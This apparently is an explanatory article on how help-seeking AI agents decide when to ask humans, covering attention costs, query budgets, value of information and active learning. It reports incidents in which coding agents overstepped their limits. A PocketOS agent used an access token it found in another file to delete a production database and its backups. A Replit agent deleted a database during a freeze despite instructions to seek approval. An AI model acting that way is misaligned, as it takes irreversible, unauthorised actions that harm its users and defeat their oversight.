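# Query Budgets and the Cost of Human Attention in Help-Seeking Agents

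## Help-seeking agents and the cost of a question

A help-seeking agent is an AI system that can pause or hedge a decision and ask someone else what to do. Such systems now write code, place orders and serve customers, and all of these tasks involve decisions that the instructions leave open. A person can often settle such a decision in a sentence. But that person has other work and can answer only a limited number of questions a day, so the agent needs a rule for which questions to ask.

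On 24 April 2026, a coding agent faced a decision of this sort at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Gizmochina, which relayed the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working in a test environment where the account credentials did not match. It could act on its best guess about how to get past the mismatch, decline by stopping and leaving the job to Crane, or ask him.

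The agent searched the codebase, found an access token in a separate file and used it to send a command that deleted a storage volume. The volume belonged to the company's live database, and the same call to the cloud provider also deleted the backups, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage that followed lasted 30 hours.

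In hindsight, a question to Crane seems a very small interruption. But the agent didn't know how things would turn out, and a rule strict enough to stop it here would probably also stop it at many credential errors it could have fixed harmlessly. Each of those stops would have taken some of Crane's time.

### The basic terms

An overseer is a person whose job includes answering agents' questions. A query is one request for help, whether the agent wants an action, a label, an approval or a fact. Theorists use a more abstract figure, the mentor, who answers a query by showing the action the mentor would take. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the mentor a fixed policy, which assigns one action to each situation. The policy doesn't have to be the best one, and another AI can serve as the mentor.

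An agent's query rate is the share of its decisions on which it asks for help. An agent that makes 200 decisions and asks on 10 of them has a query rate of 5%. A query budget is a limit on the number of queries over a task, a training run or a period. According to Anthropic usage data relayed by Cosmic, a software vendor, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. The first figure is close to a query rate.

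Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, trace the idea of asking under uncertainty to Eric Horvitz, who argued in 1999 that software should weigh costs and benefits when choosing between acting and engaging its user. In AI safety, asking became a way for a learner to avoid disasters that would be too harmful to discover by trial. Plaut and colleagues name Mindermann and colleagues (2018), Kosoy (2019) and Cohen and Hutter (2020) among those who combined asking for help with explicit probabilities over how the world might work.

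### What a question costs

Attention cost is everything a query costs: the overseer's time to read and answer it, the interruption of whatever the overseer was doing, and the delay to the agent's own work. Wang and colleagues price these separately. In their running example a manager has several purchasing agents, each handling one order and each missing a specification, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The specification may or may not appear in the records of earlier orders, so an agent can search as well as ask. The total cost of a set of orders is the sum of four terms:

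- a delay charge for every period in which an order remains incomplete, higher for urgent orders
- a charge for every search of the records
- a notification charge for every question an agent submits
- an answering charge for every question the manager answers

Separating these terms changes what the agent should do. If it finds the specification in the records while its question is still waiting, it can withdraw the question, and the manager will have received a notification but spent no time answering. The harm from delay depends on what else the agent has to do. An agent with ten periods of price comparison left loses nothing if the answer takes six. Wang and colleagues show that, for this reason, more independent work can make it better to ask sooner. Having other work does not reduce the burden on the manager in the same way, and when several agents wait for the same person, one agent's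 question also delays the others.

How long a question takes to read and answer depends on how well the agent writes it. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian et al., 2026) compares two customer-service agents that each ask one question. One asks the customer to confirm their only order, and the other proposes a replacement that only the customer can approve. Counting questions would give both agents the same score. The paper's measure instead adds one unit for any question, up to one more for the effort of reading it, and up to one more if the agent could have done without it. Human judges compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions and, excluding ties, agreed with the measure 75% of the time about which conversation had taken more effort.

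The effect of an interruption is harder to measure. The most useful field evidence comes from *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007), which logged the computer activity of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. After an email alert, people spent an average of nine and a half minutes away before returning to any of the programs they had left. When they had responded to the alert immediately, they then took another sixteen and a half minutes on average to get back to where they had been. For instant messages, the averages were eight and eleven minutes.

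The standard deviations of these numbers exceed the means, so many interruptions took little time and a few took much more. Iqbal and Horvitz counted a switch as caused by an alert if it came within 15 seconds, which is only a reasonable guess about cause. People also spent much of the lost time on other messages and programs they opened after they had stopped working. If an overseer answers an agent's question and then reads the news, the time spent reading is also lost, even though the question didn't require it.

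A similar-looking figure in *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) measures time away from a task. The researchers shadowed 24 office workers and found that when people resumed externally interrupted work the same day, they returned to it after an average of 22 minutes and 37 seconds. Across all interruptions, including self-imposed ones, the workers had turned to about two other pieces of work in between. They presumably spent most of the time away working, so the figure should not be used in a calculation as the time needed to recover.

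People lose much less time to interruptions in controlled experiments. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, most of them German university students, answered a set of emails with and without questions from a supposed supervisor. Excluding the time spent on the questions, interrupted participants finished faster, in about 20 and a half minutes against nearly 23, with no more errors. They also wrote slightly shorter emails and reported more stress (over 9 on a 20-point scale, against just under 7). Whether the supervisor's question concerned the task at hand made no difference to speed. On simple laboratory tasks, people took about half a second to resume work after an interruption in *Opportune moments for task interruptions* and between two and four seconds in *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*.

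No single number covers this range, and none of the participants in these studies was answering an AI agent. For an overseer doing demanding work of their own, the eleven to seventeen minutes that Iqbal and Horvitz measured for resuming a task is a defensible planning figure, with a very wide margin. A few seconds may be more accurate for someone who only answers queries all day, because they have less to resume.

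### What an answer can settle

A query is worth a person's time only if the answer can improve the agent's decision. Suppose two purchasing agents each estimate a 50% chance that their order will be satisfactory. One does not know whether the manager will accept a three-week delivery. The other knows what the manager wants but does not know whether a storm will close the port. If both ask whenever their confidence falls below 70%, both will interrupt the manager. Her answer will resolve the first agent's uncertainty but not the second's, though both questions take the same amount of her time.

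Doubt about the manager's wishes is reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty, because somebody or something could supply the missing knowledge. Uncertainty about the storm is irreducible, or aleatoric, because it comes from chance and no answer can remove it. A single confidence score combines the two, so it is a poor basis for deciding when to ask a question.

Whether a question can help also depends on whom the agent asks. Zhang and colleagues rate a question as valuable only if the conversation does not already contain the answer, the agent cannot look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it. In one of their tests, a simulated user holds clues that narrow down a research question but does not know the answer to it. The agent benefits from asking this user for a clue but wastes a query by asking for the answer, even though a search could find it.

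An agent can still have a useful question to ask when its uncertainty comes from chance events. The manager cannot forecast the storm, but she can say how much risk of a late delivery she is willing to accept, and the agent may need that answer to choose between a ship and a plane.

### Mistakes that someone can repair

How much a wrong guess matters depends on whether anyone can undo it. If a mistake is repairable, the harm is limited to the work of repairing it and the disruption in the meantime, and the agent may learn from it. Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees rely on mistakes being repairable because, as Plaut and colleagues describe them, they essentially try every behaviour and keep what works. After an irreparable mistake, the agent has no later attempt in which to use what it learned. Plaut and colleagues call any irreparable harm a catastrophe, whether it is a serious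 medical error, a crashed robotic vehicle or a society-wide disaster. An agent that must avoid such harm has to get its knowledge from someone else before it acts.

The PocketOS deletion is hard to classify as either repairable or irreparable. A company can normally restore a lost database from its backups, but here the same command destroyed the backups too. Yet the loss was not final. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), admittedly a weak source, reports that the cloud provider's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, though full reconstruction was likely to take weeks. Whether the mistake could be repaired therefore depended on where the backups were stored and how much the provider could help. An agent in this position may benefit more from asking whether an action can be undone than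 from asking about the task itself. That uncertainty is reducible, since someone at the company or the provider can usually resolve it.

### A price on each query or a limit on their number

Designers can account for the scarcity of overseers' time by assigning each question a cost. The agent then asks whenever the expected benefit of an answer, its value of information, exceeds that cost. As an illustration, Zhang and colleagues set the cost of one unit of attention at 3 points of task reward on a 100-point scale. A question in their scheme uses one to three units, so it has to raise the expected reward by 3 to 9 points to cover its cost.

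The alternative is a query budget, which limits in advance how many questions the agent can ask. With a penalty for each question, the number of questions still rises with the difficulty of the work, and a run of hard tasks can produce more than anyone has time to answer. With a budget, the agent has to weigh each question against those it may need later, so the last query can be worth far more than the minutes it takes to answer. The agent may also run out just before the decision that most needs a person. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, an agent that has used up its budget has to carry on without further answers, but identity checks and confirmations required by company policy do not count towards the limit. Without that exemption, a few unnecessary questions early in a conversation could leave the agent unable to carry out a mandatory check.

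Across eight language models and four customer-service settings, agents without a limit asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one to three questions cut the attention cost by 36 to 73% and kept 86 to 94% of the reward, so many of the questions had evidently helped little. However, the customers were simulated, and failures in the benchmark harmed nobody. Giving up 6 to 14% of the reward is worthwhile when the loss means a mishandled shoe exchange, but it may be a serious mistake when some of the failures are irreparable.

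### Always asking and never asking

An agent that asks about everything saves its overseer little or no labour. If a developer could make a decision alone in one minute, and a query about it takes four minutes of their time, including the interruption, the agent saves decision time only if it asks about fewer than one in four decisions. If it asks about every decision, the developer saves time only by answering each query faster than they could have made the decision, which people do mostly by not looking closely.

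Constant questions use up the overseer's time and also make the answers worse. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users accept 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands were probably safe, as the company concedes, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, and Anthropic published it to justify a new default with fewer prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at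 least one type of action without close review. The sample was not representative and the developers were describing their own habits, but few people have a reason to overstate their inattention.

An agent that never asks for help doesn't have this safeguard at all. Claude Code has a setting that turns off every permission prompt, and Anthropic calls that setting unsafe in most situations. Careless configuration is only part of the problem. Plaut and colleagues argue that an agent that can learn only by trying things cannot tell whether an untried action will turn out well or disastrously.

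Telling an agent to ask does not by itself make it a help-seeking agent. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a change freeze, according to its user, Jason Lemkin (Fortune, 2025). It had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. An approval requirement is effective only if the surrounding software blocks the action until the answer arrives.

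Users already choose how often agents check in with them. Fortune (2026) reports that some coders let Claude Code check back less often, partly to save time. In a small survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a project on adjustable autonomy for coding agents, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two more wanted to hear from the agent only when something risky or unexpected happened.

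## Deciding whether a question is worth its cost

A developer who wants to hear from an agent only at milestones, or only when something looks risky, is guessing which answers will be worth the interruption. Decision theory offers a way to calculate this. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, described it in *Information Value Theory* (1966), and most later methods for choosing an agent's questions build on his work.

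### The value of an answer

Suppose an agent has to choose between several actions and is unsure of a fact that affects how they will turn out. For each action, it can average the utility over the possible facts, weighted by their probabilities. The highest of these averages is what it can expect if it chooses now. If it asks first, it will hear one of several answers, revise its probabilities and take whichever action then looks best. Averaging over the answers it might hear gives what it can expect if it asks. The value of the answer is the difference:

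value of an answer = expected utility of choosing after hearing it − expected utility of the best choice now

The agent should ask a question if the value of the answer exceeds the attention cost, measured in the same units. An answer has no value if the agent would make the same choice whatever the answer, even if it would learn a great deal. Before subtracting the attention cost, the value is never negative, because an agent that reads answers correctly can always do what it would have done without asking.

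Suppose an action gains 10 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is not, while declining gives 0. If the action is safe with probability p, acting has an expected utility of 10p − 1,000(1 − p). This is zero when p is about 0.990, so without an answer the agent should act if p is higher and decline if it is lower.

With a perfect answer, the agent acts only when the action is safe, so its expected utility is 10p, where p is the probability that the action is safe. At p = 0.98, the agent would decline without asking and receive 0, so the answer is worth 9.8. At p = 0.995, acting without asking has an expected utility of 4.95 and asking raises it to 9.95, a gain of 5.0. At p = 0.9999, the gain is only 0.1.

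The value of asking peaks at about 9.9, where the agent is indifferent between acting and declining. Below that point the agent would decline without an answer, so asking helps by allowing a safe action. This benefit is 10p, which grows with p, the probability that the action is safe. Above that point the agent would act, so asking helps by preventing an unsafe action, and the benefit is 1,000(1 − p), which shrinks as p rises. If a query costs 5, the agent should decline without asking when p is below 0.5, ask when p is between 0.5 and 0.995, and act without asking when p is above 0.995.

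### Answers that are sometimes wrong

Overseers make mistakes, so an agent should treat an answer as evidence and not as fact. The definition already allows for this, since the average over possible answers can include wrong ones. Suppose the overseer misjudges 5% of safe actions and 5% of unsafe ones. The values for the same action become:

| Probability that the action is safe | Best choice without asking | Value of a perfect answer | Value of an answer that is wrong 5% of the time |
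|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | decline | 8.0 | 0 |
| 0.98 | decline | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.990 | either | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.995 | act | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.9999 | act | 0.1 | 0 |

Near the peak, the overseer's errors reduce the value of asking by about a tenth. At the extremes they remove all of it, because neither answer would change what the agent should do. If the agent starts with a 0.80 probability that the action is safe and the overseer calls it safe, the probability rises only to 0.987, and the agent should still decline. If it starts at 0.9999 and the overseer objects, the objection is much more likely to be a mistake than a real warning, and the agent should still act.

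Approval fatigue mostly leads overseers to approve actions they should reject. An overseer who approves every request gives the agent no useful information, however likely the action is to be unsafe, because the answer is the same for safe and unsafe actions.

### One answer for many decisions

An answer worth 0.1 will rarely justify an interruption, but if the same answer settles 100 such cases, its total value is 10. For example, an agent that asks whether it may copy customer records to a test server may be able to apply the answer every time the task comes up.

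The multiplication works only if the agent would not discover the harm without asking. If it would notice the harm after the first unsafe action and stop, the answer prevents only one loss and is again worth about 0.1. Reuse therefore adds the most value when harm is slow to appear, as it might be if nobody noticed the copied records until an audit.

### Why a budget amounts to a price

Suppose an agent knows all the decisions it will face and can ask B questions, each taking the same amount of the overseer's time. If the answers do not affect one another's value, it should rank the decisions by the value of an answer and ask about the top B. With values of 9.8, 5.0, 3.0 and 0.1 and a budget of two, it asks about the first two. It would select the same pair if it asked whenever an answer's value exceeded a threshold set anywhere between 3.0 and 5.0. Every budget therefore has an equivalent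 threshold, and a designer can impose either one. If some questions take longer to answer than others, the agent should rank them by value per minute, which closely approximates the best selection.

Decisions usually arrive one at a time, so the agent has to use the decisions it expects to estimate how much a question must help to be worth asking. If it sets this threshold too low, it will run out of questions early, and if it sets it too high, it will finish with some unused. It should raise the threshold when the work turns out to be harder than it expected.

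### Rules for acting, asking and doing nothing

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) uses expected utility to set two thresholds. Its test system, LookOut, scanned email in Microsoft Outlook and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. A text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted this service. Acting is the best option if the user wants the service, but the most annoying if they don't. Asking is a minor interruption in either case. LookOut therefore did nothing at low probabilities, asked in a middle range and acted at high ones, as in the worked example with a query cost of 5.

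The thresholds depend on the user's situation. When someone is concentrating on another task, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, so the system requires a higher probability that the user wants help before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold falls. LookOut's users could also set the thresholds themselves. Horvitz assigned a utility directly to asking, without deriving it from what the system would do with each answer. That is adequate for a yes-or-no question about one service, but an agent with many possible questions needs some way to compare them.

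*Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010) describes an agent that plans many steps ahead and weighs each question's expected gain against its cost. For each possible answer to a question, the agent works out the plan it would then follow and compares it with its current plan. It judges both plans by the updated probabilities, because bad news can lower its expectations and still help it avoid a bad route. The agent asks the question with the largest expected gain after costs, or asks nothing if no question's expected gain exceeds its cost.

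The method is "myopic" because it treats each question as the last. Cohn and colleagues proved it optimal when the agent can ask only one question, asks it immediately, and never changes its plan after hearing the answer. In one of their small test environments, waiting to ask until the answer would change the agent's next action raised the average gain from 0.715 to 0.869. Waiting made no difference when the question was about rewards rather than the effects of actions.

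Waiting to ask can also make an agent more likely to fail. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld information from language-model agents and supplied it at different points in their work. On one set of tasks, agents missing information about the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time when they received it a tenth of the way through, but only 50% of the time when they received it three tenths of the way through. An agent should therefore delay a question only while its next steps don't depend on the answer.

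In *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011), Cohn, Durfee and Singh later applied expected myopic gain to action queries, which ask what the operator would do in a given situation. From the operator's choice, the agent infers which outcomes the operator probably prefers. They compared this method with active sampling, which asks about the situation where the agent is most uncertain what the operator would do. In a grid of 441 locations with a simulated operator, expected myopic gain chose the better first question under all four weightings of future rewards. Uncertainty alone is a poor guide because the agent may never reach the situation it is most uncertain about, or may lose little by choosing wrongly there.

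Calculating a question's expected gain takes time. Active sampling could evaluate a question about 200 times faster, and in a driving simulation the slower method did better only when the agent had about three seconds or more to choose each question. A hybrid that used active sampling to rank 16 candidates, then calculated the expected gain of as many as time allowed, matched or beat both methods at every time limit. Cohn and Singh show in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* that if a question can have only k possible responses, the agent can narrow its search without loss to questions that ask which of k decisions the user prefers.

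### Regret and calibrated confidence

All these calculations need probabilities, and a designer may not have reliable ones. The designer can instead have the agent choose questions by regret, the gap between what the agent obtains and what it could have obtained had it known the facts. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh consider an agent that does not know which features of its surroundings the user would mind it changing. The agent selects a limited number of features to ask about to minimize its largest possible regret.

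In the worked example, acting risks a regret of 1,000 and declining risks a regret of 10, so an agent that follows this rule declines if it cannot ask. A perfect answer removes the remaining regret of 10, so the agent would ask a question that costs up to 10, whatever the probability of harm. If the agent correctly estimates that the action is safe with probability 0.9999, that limit is a hundred times what the answer is worth. The rule protects the agent against a bad estimate but uses a lot of human attention on actions that are almost certainly safe.

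A simpler approach is to ask whenever confidence falls below a threshold. Raw confidence scores are often unreliable, so Allen Ren and colleagues calibrated the threshold in KnowNo (2023), a method for robots that use a language model to plan. The model scores a list of possible actions, and the designers use examples with known right answers to set the threshold so that the actions above it include a right one at a target rate, such as 85% of the time. If one action remains, the robot takes it, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

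Calibration gives the threshold a definite meaning, but only for situations like those in the examples. A target rate also doesn't distinguish minor mistakes from serious ones. In the worked example, an answer at a probability of 0.98 is worth 9.8. If an unsafe action lost 10 instead of 1,000, the same answer at that probability would be worth 0.2.

### Value of information in language-model agents

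Language models make the rule easier to apply to ordinary requests because they can propose possible intentions, questions and replies in words. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then simulates replies to each candidate question and estimates how each reply would change the probabilities. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, meaning its value minus its cost, and stops asking when no question has a positive net value.

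The researchers tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In guessing games that mixed animals with medical diagnoses, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 when each question carried a penalty of 0.05. But at a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28 for a tuned confidence threshold, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates should not, on average, do worse than by never asking. The model had probably overestimated how much its questions would help, and when the penalty is high, even a moderate overestimate leads to a loss.

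Users can also correct an agent after it acts. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) account for this in REVOIR, their method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. REVOIR estimates what the agent would gain by asking now rather than acting, receiving a correction and acting again. When corrections took little effort, it often estimated no benefit from asking first. On a household planning benchmark without corrections, REVOIR's plans satisfied 56 to 59% of user preferences with no extra training. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

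REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an agent that always asked. Timing alone can hardly explain this, since the other agent never missed a chance to ask. Part of the advantage presumably came from asking better questions and comparing several possible actions before choosing one.

Both sets of experiments used simulated users, and real people may be less helpful. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people played the operator in planning tasks such as scheduling rides. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact it needed to fix the plan, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. An agent that acts first and relies on corrections may therefore learn only that it is wrong. Even a full correction comes too late if the mistake is irreparable, as the loss of 1,000 might be.

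Tang and colleagues also tested whether current models can tell which facts are worth asking about. Their benchmark has 43 planning tasks, each with facts that only the operator knows. A solver calculates the regret from not knowing each fact, and many of the important facts have a "twin", a similar-sounding fact that leaves the best plan unchanged. In one task, the agent needs to know that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't affect the best plan.

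The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of the twins. The strongest, GPT-6.1 Sol, produced an unworkable first plan on 58% of tasks. It could solve the problems when it had the facts, since its average loss was 0.03 with full information and 0.60 when it had to ask, on a scale where a perfect plan scores 0 and an unworkable one scores 1. The agents did not use a value-of-information method, so the results show how much room such a method has to improve on a model's own judgement.

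### When the agent is confidently wrong

An agent calculates the value of an answer from its own probabilities, so it cannot use the result to check whether those probabilities are right. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 99.99% chance of being safe, when such actions are safe only 98% of the time. It values a perfect answer at 0.1 and acts without asking. The actual expected utility of acting is −10.2, and asking would have raised it to 9.8, so the answer was worth 20, or 200 times the agent's estimate.

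Some agents rarely or never ask questions. Gulati and colleagues ran three models for 100 sessions each on tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Some of the tasks were manageable without the missing detail, so an agent that didn't ask was not necessarily overconfident. More reasoning may not lead agents to ask more, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as they put more effort into reasoning.

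The most direct remedy is to check the agent's probabilities against outcomes and correct them, as KnowNo does with its threshold. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably well calibrated for guessing animals but less so for medical diagnosis, where the stakes were ten times higher. A designer can also have the agent ask about a random sample of the actions it considers safe. If 2% of those actions are unsafe, about 150 accurate answers give a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe action.

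### When disasters are rare

An agent's estimate of risk is much harder to check against experience when harm is rare. With a query cost of 0.5, the agent in the worked example should ask if one action in 1,000 is unsafe, because the answer is worth 1.0, but not if one in 10,000 is unsafe, because the answer is then worth 0.1. If the possible rates were one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, an agent would need about 30,000 safe outcomes in a row to rule out the higher one with 95% confidence. Most agents have less relevant experience than that, so their decisions depend mainly on the prior, the probability they started with.

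The experiments on expected myopic gain do not test this weakness, because Cohn and colleagues drew the true environments from the agent's own prior, which made its starting beliefs right on average. A designer who doubts the prior can have the agent calculate the value of a question over a range of plausible probabilities and ask it if any of them makes it worthwhile. With a range from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the agent above would ask. Minimax regret uses no probabilities, but it requires many more questions. A designer can also require approval for certain kinds of action regardless of the calculation, so that the person who writes the rule judges the risk of rare harm instead of the agent.

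### When questions pay only in combination

An agent that looks one question ahead can miss valuable information even when all its probabilities are right. Suppose the action in the worked example is safe only if two independent conditions hold, each with probability 0.9. The chance that both hold is 0.81, so the agent declines. If it learns that one condition holds, the probability rises to 0.9, which is still too low to act. Each question on its own is therefore worth 0, but the two answers together are worth 8.1. An agent that looks two questions ahead would ask about one condition and continue only if it holds. It would ask 1.9 questions on average, and should start asking if each costs less than about 4.3.

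Tang and colleagues found the same effect in their ride-scheduling task. A rule limiting each ride to 25 minutes had a regret of 0 when the agent knew none of the other hidden facts, but 0.141 when it knew them all. The regret for vehicle 1's return time instead fell from 0.353 to 0.007, because the other facts made it almost redundant. An agent that ranks questions one by one and asks the top B can therefore choose badly when the answers interact.

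Myopic calculation can also make an agent ask questions that aren't worth the human attention they take, because it ignores what the agent will learn anyway. In one test by Cohn and colleagues, the agent expected a gain of 0.0212 from its question. The gain fell to 0.0164 when the agent unexpectedly received one other piece of information afterwards, and to 0.0121 when it received two.

Planning the best sequence of questions would solve both problems, but the calculation is intractable in all but the simplest cases. Evaluating pairs of questions as well as single ones helps partly, but it commits the agent to the second question before it has heard the first answer. A myopic agent can use the first answer to choose its second question. In two-question tests by Cohn and colleagues, this flexibility roughly made up for the lack of foresight. The myopic agent gained 1.17 in one setting, against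 1.25 for the best fixed pair, and 2.31 against 2.13 in another. Evaluating pairs is therefore most useful when no single question seems worth asking and the agent would otherwise stop.

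## Choosing the questions that teach the most

An answer that changes nothing now can still be worth a person's time if it improves the agent's later decisions. Active learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this kind of value. An active learner starts with unlabeled examples, chooses some for a person to label, and uses those labels to find a rule for labeling the rest. Researchers compare methods by their label complexity, the number of labels a learner needs to reach a given accuracy.

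Some active learners choose from a pool, so they can look through every example before asking about any. Others receive a stream of examples and have to decide whether to ask about each one as it arrives. A help-seeking agent usually works from a stream, because it cannot search its future decisions for the most instructive one. As *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) points out, any method for streams also works on a pool, but not the other way round.

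### Finding a cut-off

Suppose a customer-service agent handles refund requests of up to $1,000. The manager approves every refund up to a limit the agent doesn't know. If the agent can ask about any amount, it should start with $500, because either answer halves the range of possible limits. If it keeps asking about the midpoint, the range is about $1 wide after ten questions.

If the agent asks about random amounts instead, most answers soon become useless. Once the manager has accepted $400 and refused $450, asking about $50 adds no information. The agent needs on the order of 1,000 random answers to find the limit as precisely. In general, if ε is the share of decisions the agent may get wrong, bisection takes about log₂(1/ε) labels and random choice takes about 1/ε. For an error rate of one in a million, as Dasgupta notes in *Two faces of active learning*, that means about 20 labels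 instead of a million.

An agent that receives requests in a stream can't choose to ask about $500, but it can limit its questions to requests between the highest amount it knows the manager accepts and the lowest it knows she refuses. If the amounts are evenly spread and the limit is $430, it will ask about 14 of the first 1,000 requests on average, and about five of the next 9,000. It learns as much as it would from asking about all 10,000, because it can work out the other answers itself.

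### Asking only where the remaining rules disagree

The refund agent uses a simple form of disagreement-based querying. The learner keeps every rule that fits the answers so far. When a new case arrives, it asks a person only if the remaining rules give different answers. There are usually far too many rules to list, but the learner can try to find two that fit the earlier answers, one that gives yes for the new case and one that gives no. If it finds both, it asks a person.

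The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures how many cases stay in dispute as the learner closes in on the right rule. Take all the rules that differ from the right one on at most a share r of cases, and find the share of cases on which any of these rules disagree. The coefficient is the largest possible ratio between the two:

θ = maximum over r of (share of cases in dispute ÷ r)

In the refund example, rules that are wrong on at most 1% of requests can set the limit slightly too low or slightly too high. Together they disagree on 2% of requests, so θ is 2. If the overseer's answers are always right and one of the rules fits them all, the learner needs roughly θ × d × log(1/ε) labels, where d measures how flexible the rules are. With random examples it needs about d/ε, so the saving is large when θ is small. But *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) notes that θ can be as high as 1/ε,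 where the formula gives no saving.

Many practical methods skip these checks and ask about whichever case the current best rule classifies with the least confidence. Dasgupta shows that this can leave errors that more questions never correct. In his example, the cases lie in four groups along a line. The group at each end holds 45% of the cases, and the two groups in between hold 5% each. The first few random questions will probably all land in the large groups, so the learner draws its boundary near the middle, inside one of the small groups. Every later question falls in that group. The learner never asks about the other small group and gets all of it wrong, however many questions it asks. A disagreement-based learner would ask about that group, because some of the remaining rules put the boundary on the other side of it.

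### When choosing barely helps

Suppose the manager accepts orders from all but one of 1,000 equally common suppliers, and the agent doesn't know which one she refuses. Each "yes" rules out only one supplier, so the agent has to ask about roughly 500 of them to have an even chance of finding the exception. Dasgupta proved in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that no way of choosing questions can do much better on problems like this. If each possible rule has a different set of exceptions, making up a small share ε of cases, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, as it would with random examples.

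The search is easier if the exceptions are common and lie next to each other. If the manager refuses a band covering 5% of amounts, the agent needs about 20 random questions to find the band and then about ten more to locate each edge. The exceptions that matter most for safety may be rare and scattered, and active learning helps least with those.

Inconsistent answers also limit the saving. Let ν be the share of cases on which even the best rule disagrees with the overseer, because the overseer makes mistakes or the rule is too simple. In the worst case, the learner needs at least about dν²/ε² labels to come within ε of the best rule, compared with dν/ε² for random examples. If ν is 10%, choosing examples well cuts the number of labels by a factor of about ten at most. For an agent facing a stream of cases, *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) shows that when ν is above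 zero, the number of queries can grow in proportion to the number of cases, so the query rate may level off instead of falling towards zero.

### Choosing what people label for language models

Developers often train language models by showing people two responses and asking which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes choosing the pairs, and the people who judge them, as a design problem under a limited annotation budget. Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a good choice helps.

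*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports significant gains over choosing pairs at random when labels are few. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties, on the grounds that the most ambiguous pairs are the most informative. But Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got the best results from pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Training on these pairs raised a model's average benchmark score by 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.046 for random pairs and 0.016 for the pairs whose ranking was most uncertain. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 large-gap pairs did better than models trained on 60,000 random ones.

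Part of the conflict comes from which model the developers are training. *Towards Optimality* is about reward models, which predict the response people will prefer. When Melikidze and colleagues trained a reward model, training on the most uncertain pairs worked about as well as training on random ones. Uncertain pairs were a poor choice only for training the model that writes the responses.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection, which made each round of training take about 20 times as long. The study tested one selection method on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method's clearest advantage was that it stopped one small model from occasionally losing much of its general ability. Both this study and *ActiveUltraFeedback* used AI judges, so neither measured how well the methods work with real people's answers.

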